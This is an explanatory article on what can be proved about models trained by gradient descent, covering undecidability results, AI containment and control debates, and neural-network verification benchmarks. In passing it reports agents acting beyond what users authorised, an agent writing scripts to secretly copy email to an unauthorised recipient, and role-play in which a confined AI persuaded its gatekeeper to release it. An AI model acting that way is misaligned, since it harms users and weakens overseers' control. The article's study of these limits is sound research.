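# What can be guaranteed about models trained by gradient descent

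## What gradient training sets and what it leaves to be learned

Gradient training, or gradient descent, is the procedure that sets the numbers inside nearly every modern AI model, from small networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions to the language models behind chatbots. Engineers choose a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the ones they want, and a computer adjusts the model's numbers in small steps that lower this measure. Engineers write the procedure but not the final numbers, so they don't write the model's behaviour line by line as they would in ordinary software. Anyone who has to rely on such a model needs to know which claims about its behaviour can be proved, which can only be tested, and how much its makers controlled what it learned.

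### A function with adjustable numbers

A model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. Its parameters, or weights, are further numbers that determine which output each input produces. If the input is text or images, a program first converts it to numbers. Most current models are neural networks, which are stacks of layers where the output of one layer is the input of the next. A layer takes a list of inputs x and computes f(Ax + b), where the table A and the list b hold parameters and f is a fixed, simple function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

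Networks with the same layout can compute different functions, depending on their parameters. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, compares two small networks that each have two inputs, three ReLU units, one output and thirteen parameters. In the first, every parameter is 0, 1 or −1, and the network always returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has parameters like 0.33 and 1.13, and it is harder to tell what it computes, even with all thirteen parameters in view. Its output is close to the larger input in some cases. It returns 3.049 for inputs of 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But it returns 0.07 for −5 and −5, so it does not approximate the maximum on all inputs.

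### One step of training

The loss is the number that training lowers: it measures how far the outputs are from those wanted on the training data. Take a model with a single parameter w, which multiplies its input by w, and a single training example, in which the input 1 should give the output 3. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (w − 3)². The gradient is the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss rises as the parameter rises. Here it is 2(w − 3). Training then applies one rule again and again:

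new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the gradient is 2(0 − 3) = −6, so the new w is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. At the next step the gradient is −4.8 and w moves to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a step size of 1, w would instead alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

The same rule applies to a large model with billions of weights. The gradient has one entry for each weight, the loss is an average over many examples, and each step usually uses only a small random batch of them.

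The loss on one example determines the answer when the model has one parameter, but not when it has two. Suppose the model computes wx + b and the single example is the input 1 with target 3. The loss is then (w + b − 3)², which is zero for every pair of numbers that sums to 3. The two parameters have the same gradient, so training moves them by equal amounts. Starting from w = 0, b = 0, training approaches w = 1.5, b = 1.5; starting from w = 2, b = 0, it approaches w = 2.5, b = 0.5. Both results fit the training data perfectly, but for the input 2, the first gives 4.5 and the second gives 5.5. The loss doesn't include the input 2, so the output there depends on the form of the function and on where training began. Real training sets are far larger, but people still use models on inputs that were not in them.

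### What people write

In a training run, people choose the architecture (the layout of the layers), the training data, the loss, and how to draw the parameters' starting values, usually at random. They also set the step size, number of steps and batch size for the optimiser, the program that applies the update rule. They do not choose the parameters' final values. Trott makes a similar distinction in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, where engineers set the conditions of training but typically not the representations or mechanisms that result. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book warning against superintelligent AI, makes the point more sharply by arguing that the readable code researchers write is the machinery for adjusting the numbers, not the AI itself.

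When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can look up every parameter and every operation that turns an input into an output. Trott explains that people mostly lack an account of how those weights produce the behaviour they observe, and of why training on one task brings other abilities along with it. It may still be possible to prove guarantees about a finished network, because it is a definite mathematical object and, as Bollig notes, follows a precise sequence of instructions. Researchers dispute whether choosing the loss and the data gives people control over what the model learns.

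The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, divides the gradient training of language models into several stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, such as passages of text whose next word it has to predict. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller dataset chosen for the behaviour or subject they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In this last stage, people write or train something that scores outputs instead of writing down the output they want.

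### Guarantees, prediction and control

A guarantee is a proven statement about a model, together with the assumptions used to prove it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of work on software-controlled machines such as robots and vehicles, found that researchers rarely state what they assume about the neural network inside. When such a guarantee fails, this makes it hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

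A model is predictable if someone can state beforehand, within a known error, how it will behave on new inputs. It is controllable if its makers can bring about the behaviour they choose and rule out other behaviour. A model can be predictable in some respect without being controllable in it. For example, a developer might know from long experience that about one answer in fifty will contain an invented reference, but not know how to prevent it. Controllability also requires more than the ability to shut a model down. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A system could be far from that situation and still have learned many things its makers never chose.

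### Three strengths of claim

Claims about a model's behaviour differ in how much they cover. An example is the claim that the output of Bollig's second network, the sloppy one, is within 0.25 of the larger input.

The claim holds in the trials that were run. The three results in the lecture notes are off by 0.049, 0.026 and 0.21. On their own, these results cover only those three pairs of numbers.

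Whether the claim holds for every input in a set depends on the set. It is false over all possible inputs, since the pair −5 and −5 is a counterexample. But when both numbers lie between 0 and 30 and the second is at least as large as the first, the third ReLU unit always gives zero and the other two pass their inputs through unchanged, so the whole network reduces to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07. It follows that the output is always within 0.16 of the larger input. This is a small guarantee, but it covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried.

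A claim about the average over a distribution depends on which inputs occur and how often. If 99 of every 100 pairs that a user sends fall in the set just described, the output is within 0.25 at least 99% of the time. Another user who sends pairs like 10 and 0, for which the network returns 10.85, gets a much worse rate from the same weights. An average also doesn't limit how large the errors are in the remaining 1% of cases, or which users they affect.

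The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers in verification, control and machine learning, compares the methods behind these claims in similar terms. Worst-case guarantees, which hold for every input in a set, give the strongest assurance, but they are hard to get for large models and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs and can miss rare events. Testing gives no formal guarantee, but the report still considers it crucial for systems whose failures are serious.

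### Three claims to keep in view

Claim A: a small aircraft collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

The network comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) turned claim A into a statement about these numbers. The claim covers every case in which the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees)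 of directly ahead, and its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly head-on. The drone must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more. In all these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues posed the claim for 42 of the 45 networks. The three they left out are for cases in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, presumably because the same advice can be correct in those cases. The claim covers every input in a set, so trials cannot establish it. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot prove that a network whose inputs vary continuously has no faults.

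Claim B: a language model answers at most 1 in 100 questions of a stated kind wrongly.

This is a claim about an average, and it allows for some errors, which is realistic. On evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists producing text free of false statements "with very high reliability" among the things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do. Claim B depends heavily on the words "of a stated kind", because questions about medicines worded as in an examination come from a different distribution than questions about the same medicines as worried patients type them. According to the same report, these systems can give inconsistent outputs even to identical inputs, so the 1 in 100 has to cover variation in the answers as well as in the choice of question.

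Claim C: a language-model agent never acts outside the scope its user authorised.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, that it can use to carry out a task in several steps. Claim C contains the same "never" as claim A, but its boundary isn't defined as a region of numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Conventional software sets the boundary with access rules that permit or forbid an action, while an agent gets its authority mostly from instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context. In their example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent gives her a list but also archives and deletes some of them itself. She lost nothing of value, because those emails were only promotions and low-priority threads, but claim C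 concerns whether the agent went beyond what she asked for, and it did.

Zhang and colleagues ran 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software on 286 tasks, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the tasks put the agents under pressure to overstep and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. Claim C is still false of all 24 combinations, because it includes the word "never" and a single failure disproves it.

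The Hindustan Times also reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Claim C as it stands does not settle whether writing the scripts was already an act outside the agent's scope.

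## Stating a claim about a model so that it can be checked

Claims A, B and C are in ordinary language, and nobody can prove or refute them until someone defines exactly what their words cover. A specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, provides part of that definition. The person making the claim also has to say which system it concerns and what they are assuming.

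### Six things to settle

1. Name the object. It can be one fixed set of weights, the procedure that trained them, or the deployed system with its instructions, tools and filters. A proof about one set of weights lapses when the developer trains the model further. A claim about the procedure has to hold for whatever weights the procedure may produce.
2. Give the set of inputs, as a region of numbers, a list, or a distribution that fixes how often each input occurs.
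3. State the required output for those inputs, in terms that a program or a human marker can apply without guessing.
4. Choose the strength of the claim: every input in the set, the average over a distribution, or only the trials that someone ran.
5. Set the tolerated error. For a claim about every input it is zero, and an average needs a number.
6. List the assumptions, for example that the sensors report the true distance, or that next year's users will ask the same sort of question as this year's.

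The third step usually causes the most trouble. Bollig gives the example of a network that labels pictures of animals. The network is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network.

People therefore often specify something weaker. One of Bollig's examples is robustness, which requires that changing the pixels of any picture in a given set by no more than a stated total leaves its label the same. Another is fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. These conditions compare the network's outputs with each other, so nobody has to define a dog or a good borrower. They also leave a lot out, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust.

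### The three claims written out

Claim A is easy to state in this form because Katz and colleagues had already turned its words into numbers. The object is each of 42 networks with fixed weights. Let d be the distance to the other aircraft in feet, θ the angle at which it appears, ψ the difference in heading, v the drone's speed and u the other aircraft's speed. Let s₁ be the score for "clear of conflict" and s₂ to s₅ those for the other four pieces of advice. The network recommends the advice with the lowest score.

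Condition on the inputs: 1,500 ≤ d ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and u ≥ 960.

Condition on the outputs: at least one of s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ is lower than s₁.

The claim is that every input meeting the first condition produces outputs meeting the second. Five numbers in the region for which s₁ is the lowest score, or tied for lowest, would refute it. Proving it means showing that no such numbers exist. Stating the claim this way shows how narrow it is. It doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and a network that advised a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. It also assumes that the five numbers describe the real encounter.

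Claim B requires more decisions. Its object has to include the settings that control how the model picks its words, since these affect the answers. The claim also needs a distribution of questions and a marking scheme that settles whether "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. That choice can change the error rate of a model that declines every question from 0% to 100%.

As written, Claim C does not fit the form at all. Its required output is "an action inside the scope the user authorised", but the user in Zhang and colleagues' example never described a scope. She asked which emails she could archive or delete. Suppose someone lists what that request authorises: searching the mailbox, reading messages and replying to her. Claim C then becomes the condition that every action in the record of a run is on the list, which a short program can check. Only writing the list takes judgement. A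 request to "clean up my inbox" needs a different list, and two careful people might disagree about whether that list should include deletion.

The list also has to describe actions at the right level. A programming agent, for example, needs permission to write files. With that permission, it can write a script that secretly copies outgoing mail and still be within its scope until someone runs the script. The list could forbid writing any program that would send mail to an outsider if run. That condition is precise, but no algorithm can check it for all programs.

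### Questions that no algorithm settles

A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case, and undecidable otherwise. In the 1930s Alan Turing found the best-known undecidable question, the halting problem, which is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

For the proof, suppose a checker could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. We could then write a program, called Contrary, that takes the text of a program and runs the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the checker's answer is that it loops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such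 checker exists.

Because of the halting problem, no checker can tell, for every script, whether it will send mail. For any program T and input I, we can write a script that first runs T on I, with no effect outside the computer's memory, and then sends the mail. The script sends the mail if and only if T stops, so a checker that worked for every script could solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof with a step that harms humans in place of the mail. It concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone.

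Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, is about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on what a program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues describe it as covering any property that some machines have and others don't, which is too broad, because it is easy to decide whether a program's text is longer than a page. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this restriction to challenge their conclusion about containment. Two programs can give the same outputs even though one of them first writes a secret into memory and then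 erases it. Anyone watching the memory can read the secret. If "contained" rules out such leaks, one program is contained and the other isn't, although they compute the same thing, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox grants that it does apply under his opponents' definition, which depends only on outputs. He also suspects that his stricter kind of containment is undecidable, and supports this with role-play experiments in which a person playing a confined AI persuaded the gatekeeper to release it in three of five attempts. Those experiments test persuasion and have little bearing on whether an algorithm for deciding containment exists.

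A small change to a question can make it decidable. Whether a script ever sends mail is undecidable, but in principle we can easily check whether it does so within its first million steps by running it for that many steps on an isolated computer.

### When a perfect guard can exist

Developers often place a guard, a program that blocks or passes each output, between a language model and its users. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) works out when such a guard can be free of mistakes. It defines a policy as the set of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound.

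The theorem assumes that the model always finishes and that it can emit every finite string of characters, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. Under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction is immediate. If an algorithm decides which strings are forbidden, the guard can run that algorithm and block accordingly. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. The following steps decide whether any given string is forbidden:

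1. Go through all combinations of a prompt and a sequence of random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until the model emits the string. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
2. Run the guard on the string, together with the prompt that produced it.
3. If the guard blocks the string, it is forbidden. If the guard passes it, it is permitted.

The verdict is right because the guard is exact and the string is a real output for that prompt. So an exact guard gives us an algorithm that decides the policy, and if no such algorithm exists, there can be no exact guard.

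Every sound guard for an undecidable policy blocks infinitely many permitted strings. Suppose a sound guard blocked only finitely many. Someone could then list them in a table and correct the guard by treating a string as permitted if the guard passes it or the table contains it, and as forbidden otherwise. Since a sound guard passes only permitted strings, the corrected guard would decide the policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is undecidable. The argument requires only that the finite table exists, so nobody has to know what is in it. By the same reasoning, a guard for such a policy that passes every permitted string also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

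The proof doesn't depend on how the guard works, so it covers a guard that is itself a language model. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, any guard that makes random choices gives the wrong verdict on some output with probability at least one half.

The remaining question is which policies are undecidable. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, and a guard that searches for those phrases enforces it exactly. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is undecidable, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, although the same policy is decidable for sentences that use only addition. A policy that forbids programs that would perform a harmful action is undecidable, for the reason given in the mail script example. The preprint also covers messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but that proof assumes a recipient who carries out every encoded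 program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and Amer and colleagues write that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### How far the theorems reach

Amer and colleagues also prove that a guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still be very accurate, because the mistakes may fall on strings the model almost never emits. For any distribution over outputs, some finite collection of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model emits. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and the chance that it blocks a permitted output is below 0.1%. Such a guard exists for every policy, including the undecidable ones. There is no general algorithm for building these guards, since it would have to sort any collection of strings into permitted and forbidden, but the theorem does not set a minimum average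 error.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is searching for the errors. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard one time in ten, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the assumed distribution of use and kind of adversary.

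The theorem also requires a model that can emit strings of any length, but real systems have a length limit. With a limit, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so a guard can be exact by checking each output against a complete list. That list may be extremely long, since 26 letters and a space alone give about 10¹⁴³¹ strings of 1,000 characters. Some policies allow a much shorter test, but others may not. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any length limit and produce the matching guard, but that doesn't rule out a practical guard for a particular limit. The obstacle for a real system is the time and memory the guard needs, which the theorem doesn't measure.

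*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a fixed network's input always has L bits, someone could in principle check its output on all 2ᴸ inputs. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs of 32 bits each, which makes about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ cases, far too many to run. Bollig avoids trying every case by translating the whole ReLU network into a formula that uses only addition, multiplication by constants and comparison. Each unit outputs either zero or its incoming sum, and the formula includes both cases. An algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, even though the inputs range over infinitely many real numbers. Claim A is therefore decidable for each of the 42 networks, though the computation may take a very long time.

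Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about individual ordinary programs either. Amer and colleagues mention an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices, whose developers proved it correct. They didn't need an algorithm for judging all possible kernels, only an argument about the one they had written.

The containment result of Alfonseca and colleagues is narrower than their title suggests. They define a superintelligent machine as one that can simulate any program on any input, and they require a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it run otherwise. Under that definition, the result holds even for one fixed machine, because its input can include any program. But it rules out only a method that is right in every case. A strategy that also blocks some harmless runs is still possible, as is a monitor that stops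 a specified action when the machine attempts it.

They reply that restrictions would defeat the purpose. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty, they argue, would take the state of the world as its input. This may be right, but it is a judgement about which restricted systems would still be useful, and computability theory doesn't settle it.

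Melo and colleagues accept the same mathematics but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if no method can assess every model, developers should build models of a kind that can be assessed. They assume a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless stock answer. The system then gives an output that the judge accepts for every input, as long as the model always finishes running. This is consistent with the exact-guard theorem, because assuming such a judge amounts to assuming a decidable policy. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

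A single pass through a network always finishes, and developers cap the number of words a language model writes, but an agent runs the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues put great weight on halting. They propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop, and write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment. Halting alone is not enough for this. For example, a program could take a text, run some other program T for as many steps as the text has characters, and misbehave only if T stops in that time. This program finishes on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether T halts, which no algorithm can do for every T. A fixed cap on the number of steps does make the question decidable, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

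Their answer to the objection that real computers have finite memory has a similar gap. They argue that checking a computer takes a much bigger one, which takes a still bigger one to check, so some machine always remains unchecked. This is a fair concern about a checker meant for every program a computer could hold, but it doesn't apply to a particular program designed to be easy to check, whose proof may be short.

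### The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "safer AI" that is never 100% safe. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they work on solving it, and he found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem can be. He defines that problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks a solution for that case would cover the easier ones and people may get only one attempt at it.

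He then illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that exercise would be good for them.

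Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both control over a machine and safety. A machine under human control can act unsafely, because people give contradictory, mistaken and sometimes malicious orders. If the machine makes the decisions instead, people are no longer in control. He also rejects partial solutions, because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity itself could be lost.

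This argument doesn't rest on Rice's theorem. It depends mostly on two of the choices listed at the start of this section, taking a self-improving superintelligence as the object and zero as the tolerated error. By that standard nobody safely controls a car either, since drivers make mistakes and some mean harm. Yampolskiy would answer that a car can't end the human species, so the disagreement is over whether a system that could do so must meet a standard of zero error. For someone who would accept a very small risk, the dilemma doesn't rule out a machine between his extremes, one that follows most orders and refuses those on a list.

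The burden of proof can also fall on those who claim that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a deeply pessimistic writer on AI risk, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence that it can't be solved. Neither remark is a reason to believe that control is possible. Before he argues for his conclusion, Yampolskiy writes that nobody currently knows the status of the problem with any confidence.

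He quotes an argument from another author that again changes what the claim is about. Even if a developer proves an advanced system safe, someone else could copy it, remove the safety features and distribute the result. No proof about a model's weights can rule this out, because the claim covers every advanced system in the world and everyone who might alter one.

Yampolskiy kept to his position when he gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, he said that no large AI company had published even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence. He urged members to favour narrow systems for specific problems, such as protein folding, and to keep general superintelligence from being built. In 2020 he had described a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe as "fully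 controllable" because people can verify it from its source code. The collision-avoidance networks are also narrow in his sense, but their source code is a few lines of arithmetic and a long table of numbers, so nobody can verify claim A just by reading it.

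## Proving a property of one trained network

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and a specification and tries to prove that every allowed input gives an acceptable output. It returns "proved", "refuted" along with an input that breaks the specification, or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. A verifier can check claim A, which nobody can do by reading the table of weights.

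### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and this output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that y is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in this range. Large networks can't be checked by inspection like this, so a verifier calculates limits on each unit's output for the whole range of inputs at once.

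The simplest bounds are intervals. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. That is above 1.5, so interval bounds can't prove the claim. The bound is too high because it allows both units to equal 1 at the same time, although the first equals 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the rule behind a widely used method called CROWN. Suppose a unit's incoming sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. ReLU(z) then never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

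ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Therefore ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, which proves the claim.

For a lower bound, any line λz with a slope λ from 0 to 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. For example, suppose a network computes d = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. To bound d from above, the verifier takes the upper line for the first term and subtracts the lower line for the second, which gives (x + 1)/2 − λx. With λ = 0, this reaches 1 at x = 1. With λ = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 1/2, and no other slope does better. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes. Because every slope in the range gives a true bound, a bad search can't make the verifier accept a false claim,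 though it can make the verifier miss a proof.

Although d is always 0, the verifier cannot prove that d is at most 0.25, even with the best slope. To prove this bound, it has to split the problem into cases.

### Splitting into cases

If x is at least 0, both units in the network that computes d pass x through unchanged, so d = x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so d is again 0. Splitting at x = 0 also tightens the interval bounds for y. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. The same argument works for the other half.

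A unit is undecided on a region if its incoming sum is positive for some inputs there and negative for others. Once every unit is decided, the network is a linear function on that region, and linear programming finds its exact maximum. Each undecided unit has two possible states, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ cases. That is 1,024 cases for 10 units and more than a billion for 30. If all 300 units of a collision-avoidance network were undecided, there would be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

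Branch-and-bound can avoid most of these cases. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the region, calculates tighter bounds for each part, and splits only the parts that are still undecided. One split can also decide several units, as splitting at x = 0 did for both units above. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, uses a graphics processor to compute bounds for thousands of parts in parallel. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, while branch-and-bound is complete because it continues until it has an answer. Reaching that answer may take exponential time.

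Katz and colleagues showed that finding an input that breaks a specification of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but a method that could find one quickly in every case would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One of those problems, 3-SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. We can turn any such puzzle into a question about a network with one hidden layer:

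1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let every input range from 0 to 1.
2. For each condition, add a unit that is 1 if the condition is broken and 0 if it is met. For the condition above, ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) does this.
3. For each variable x, add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. Let the output be the sum of all these terms.

The output is never negative, and it is 0 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. The claim "the output is always above 0" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could settle every such claim quickly could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

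The result covers the worst case over all networks, so we can't use it to predict how long any particular network will take. It does mean that a proof can be much harder to check than a refutation. A refutation is a single input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and someone who wants to confirm it usually has to trust the verifier.

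### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues proved claim A for all 42 networks they checked. Claim A is one of ten properties that have since become a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers that began in 2020. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 questions. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers each settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47.

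Since claim A holds for the 42 networks, the 47 refutations must concern other properties or the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. A refutation of claim A on one of those three doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Each refutation of another property gives an engineer five specific numbers to examine, which is often more useful than a proof.

These networks are well suited to verification because they have only five inputs. A verifier can therefore cut the input space into smaller boxes instead of splitting on hidden units. For an image of 3,000 numbers, halving each input range once would give 2³⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

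### How much the verifiers can settle

The 2025 competition scored seven verifiers on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related questions about one or more networks. All verifiers ran on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours in total for each benchmark. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The best verifier on each benchmark then received 100 and the others a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 questions counted as much as one with 1,080.

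Sixteen benchmarks formed the main track, because at least half of the participants had voted for them. They contained 2,699 questions.

| Verifier | Score (of 1,600) | Accepted proofs | Accepted refutations | Share settled | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 90% | 5 | 17 |
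| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 78% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 69% | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 41% | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 53% | 55 | 437 |

The scores, proofs, refutations and shares follow the strict rule, under which a counterexample had to break the specification when the organisers reran it. The lenient rule also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking it by up to one millionth. The choice of rule matters a lot for some verifiers, for reasons given at the end of this section.

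The 95% share depends on which questions people submitted, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. Two fifths of the questions came from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN left open were about networks that classify images, and 71 of them came from one benchmark, CIFAR-100. On the nine benchmarks outside the main track, it settled 606 of 749 questions, or 81%. Its developers had also proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks. Nothing suggests this was improper, but a team tends to know which problems suit its methods.

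Selection can also lower a verifier's score. For CIFAR-100, the proposers kept the benchmark hard by removing the images that plain CROWN could already handle. A low score on such a benchmark doesn't mean that the verifier would do badly on a random image.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a larger contest, with 13 verifiers, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN won again. A newcomer called vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, so a language model wrote much of a program meant to prove properties of neural networks. Its high ranking in these tests is good evidence that it works, but nobody has proved that it is sound.

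Another entry, SuperSimple, first searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four other entries. Its developer intended it partly to check the benchmarks, since a benchmark is no longer useful for measuring progress if such a simple program can solve nearly all of it.

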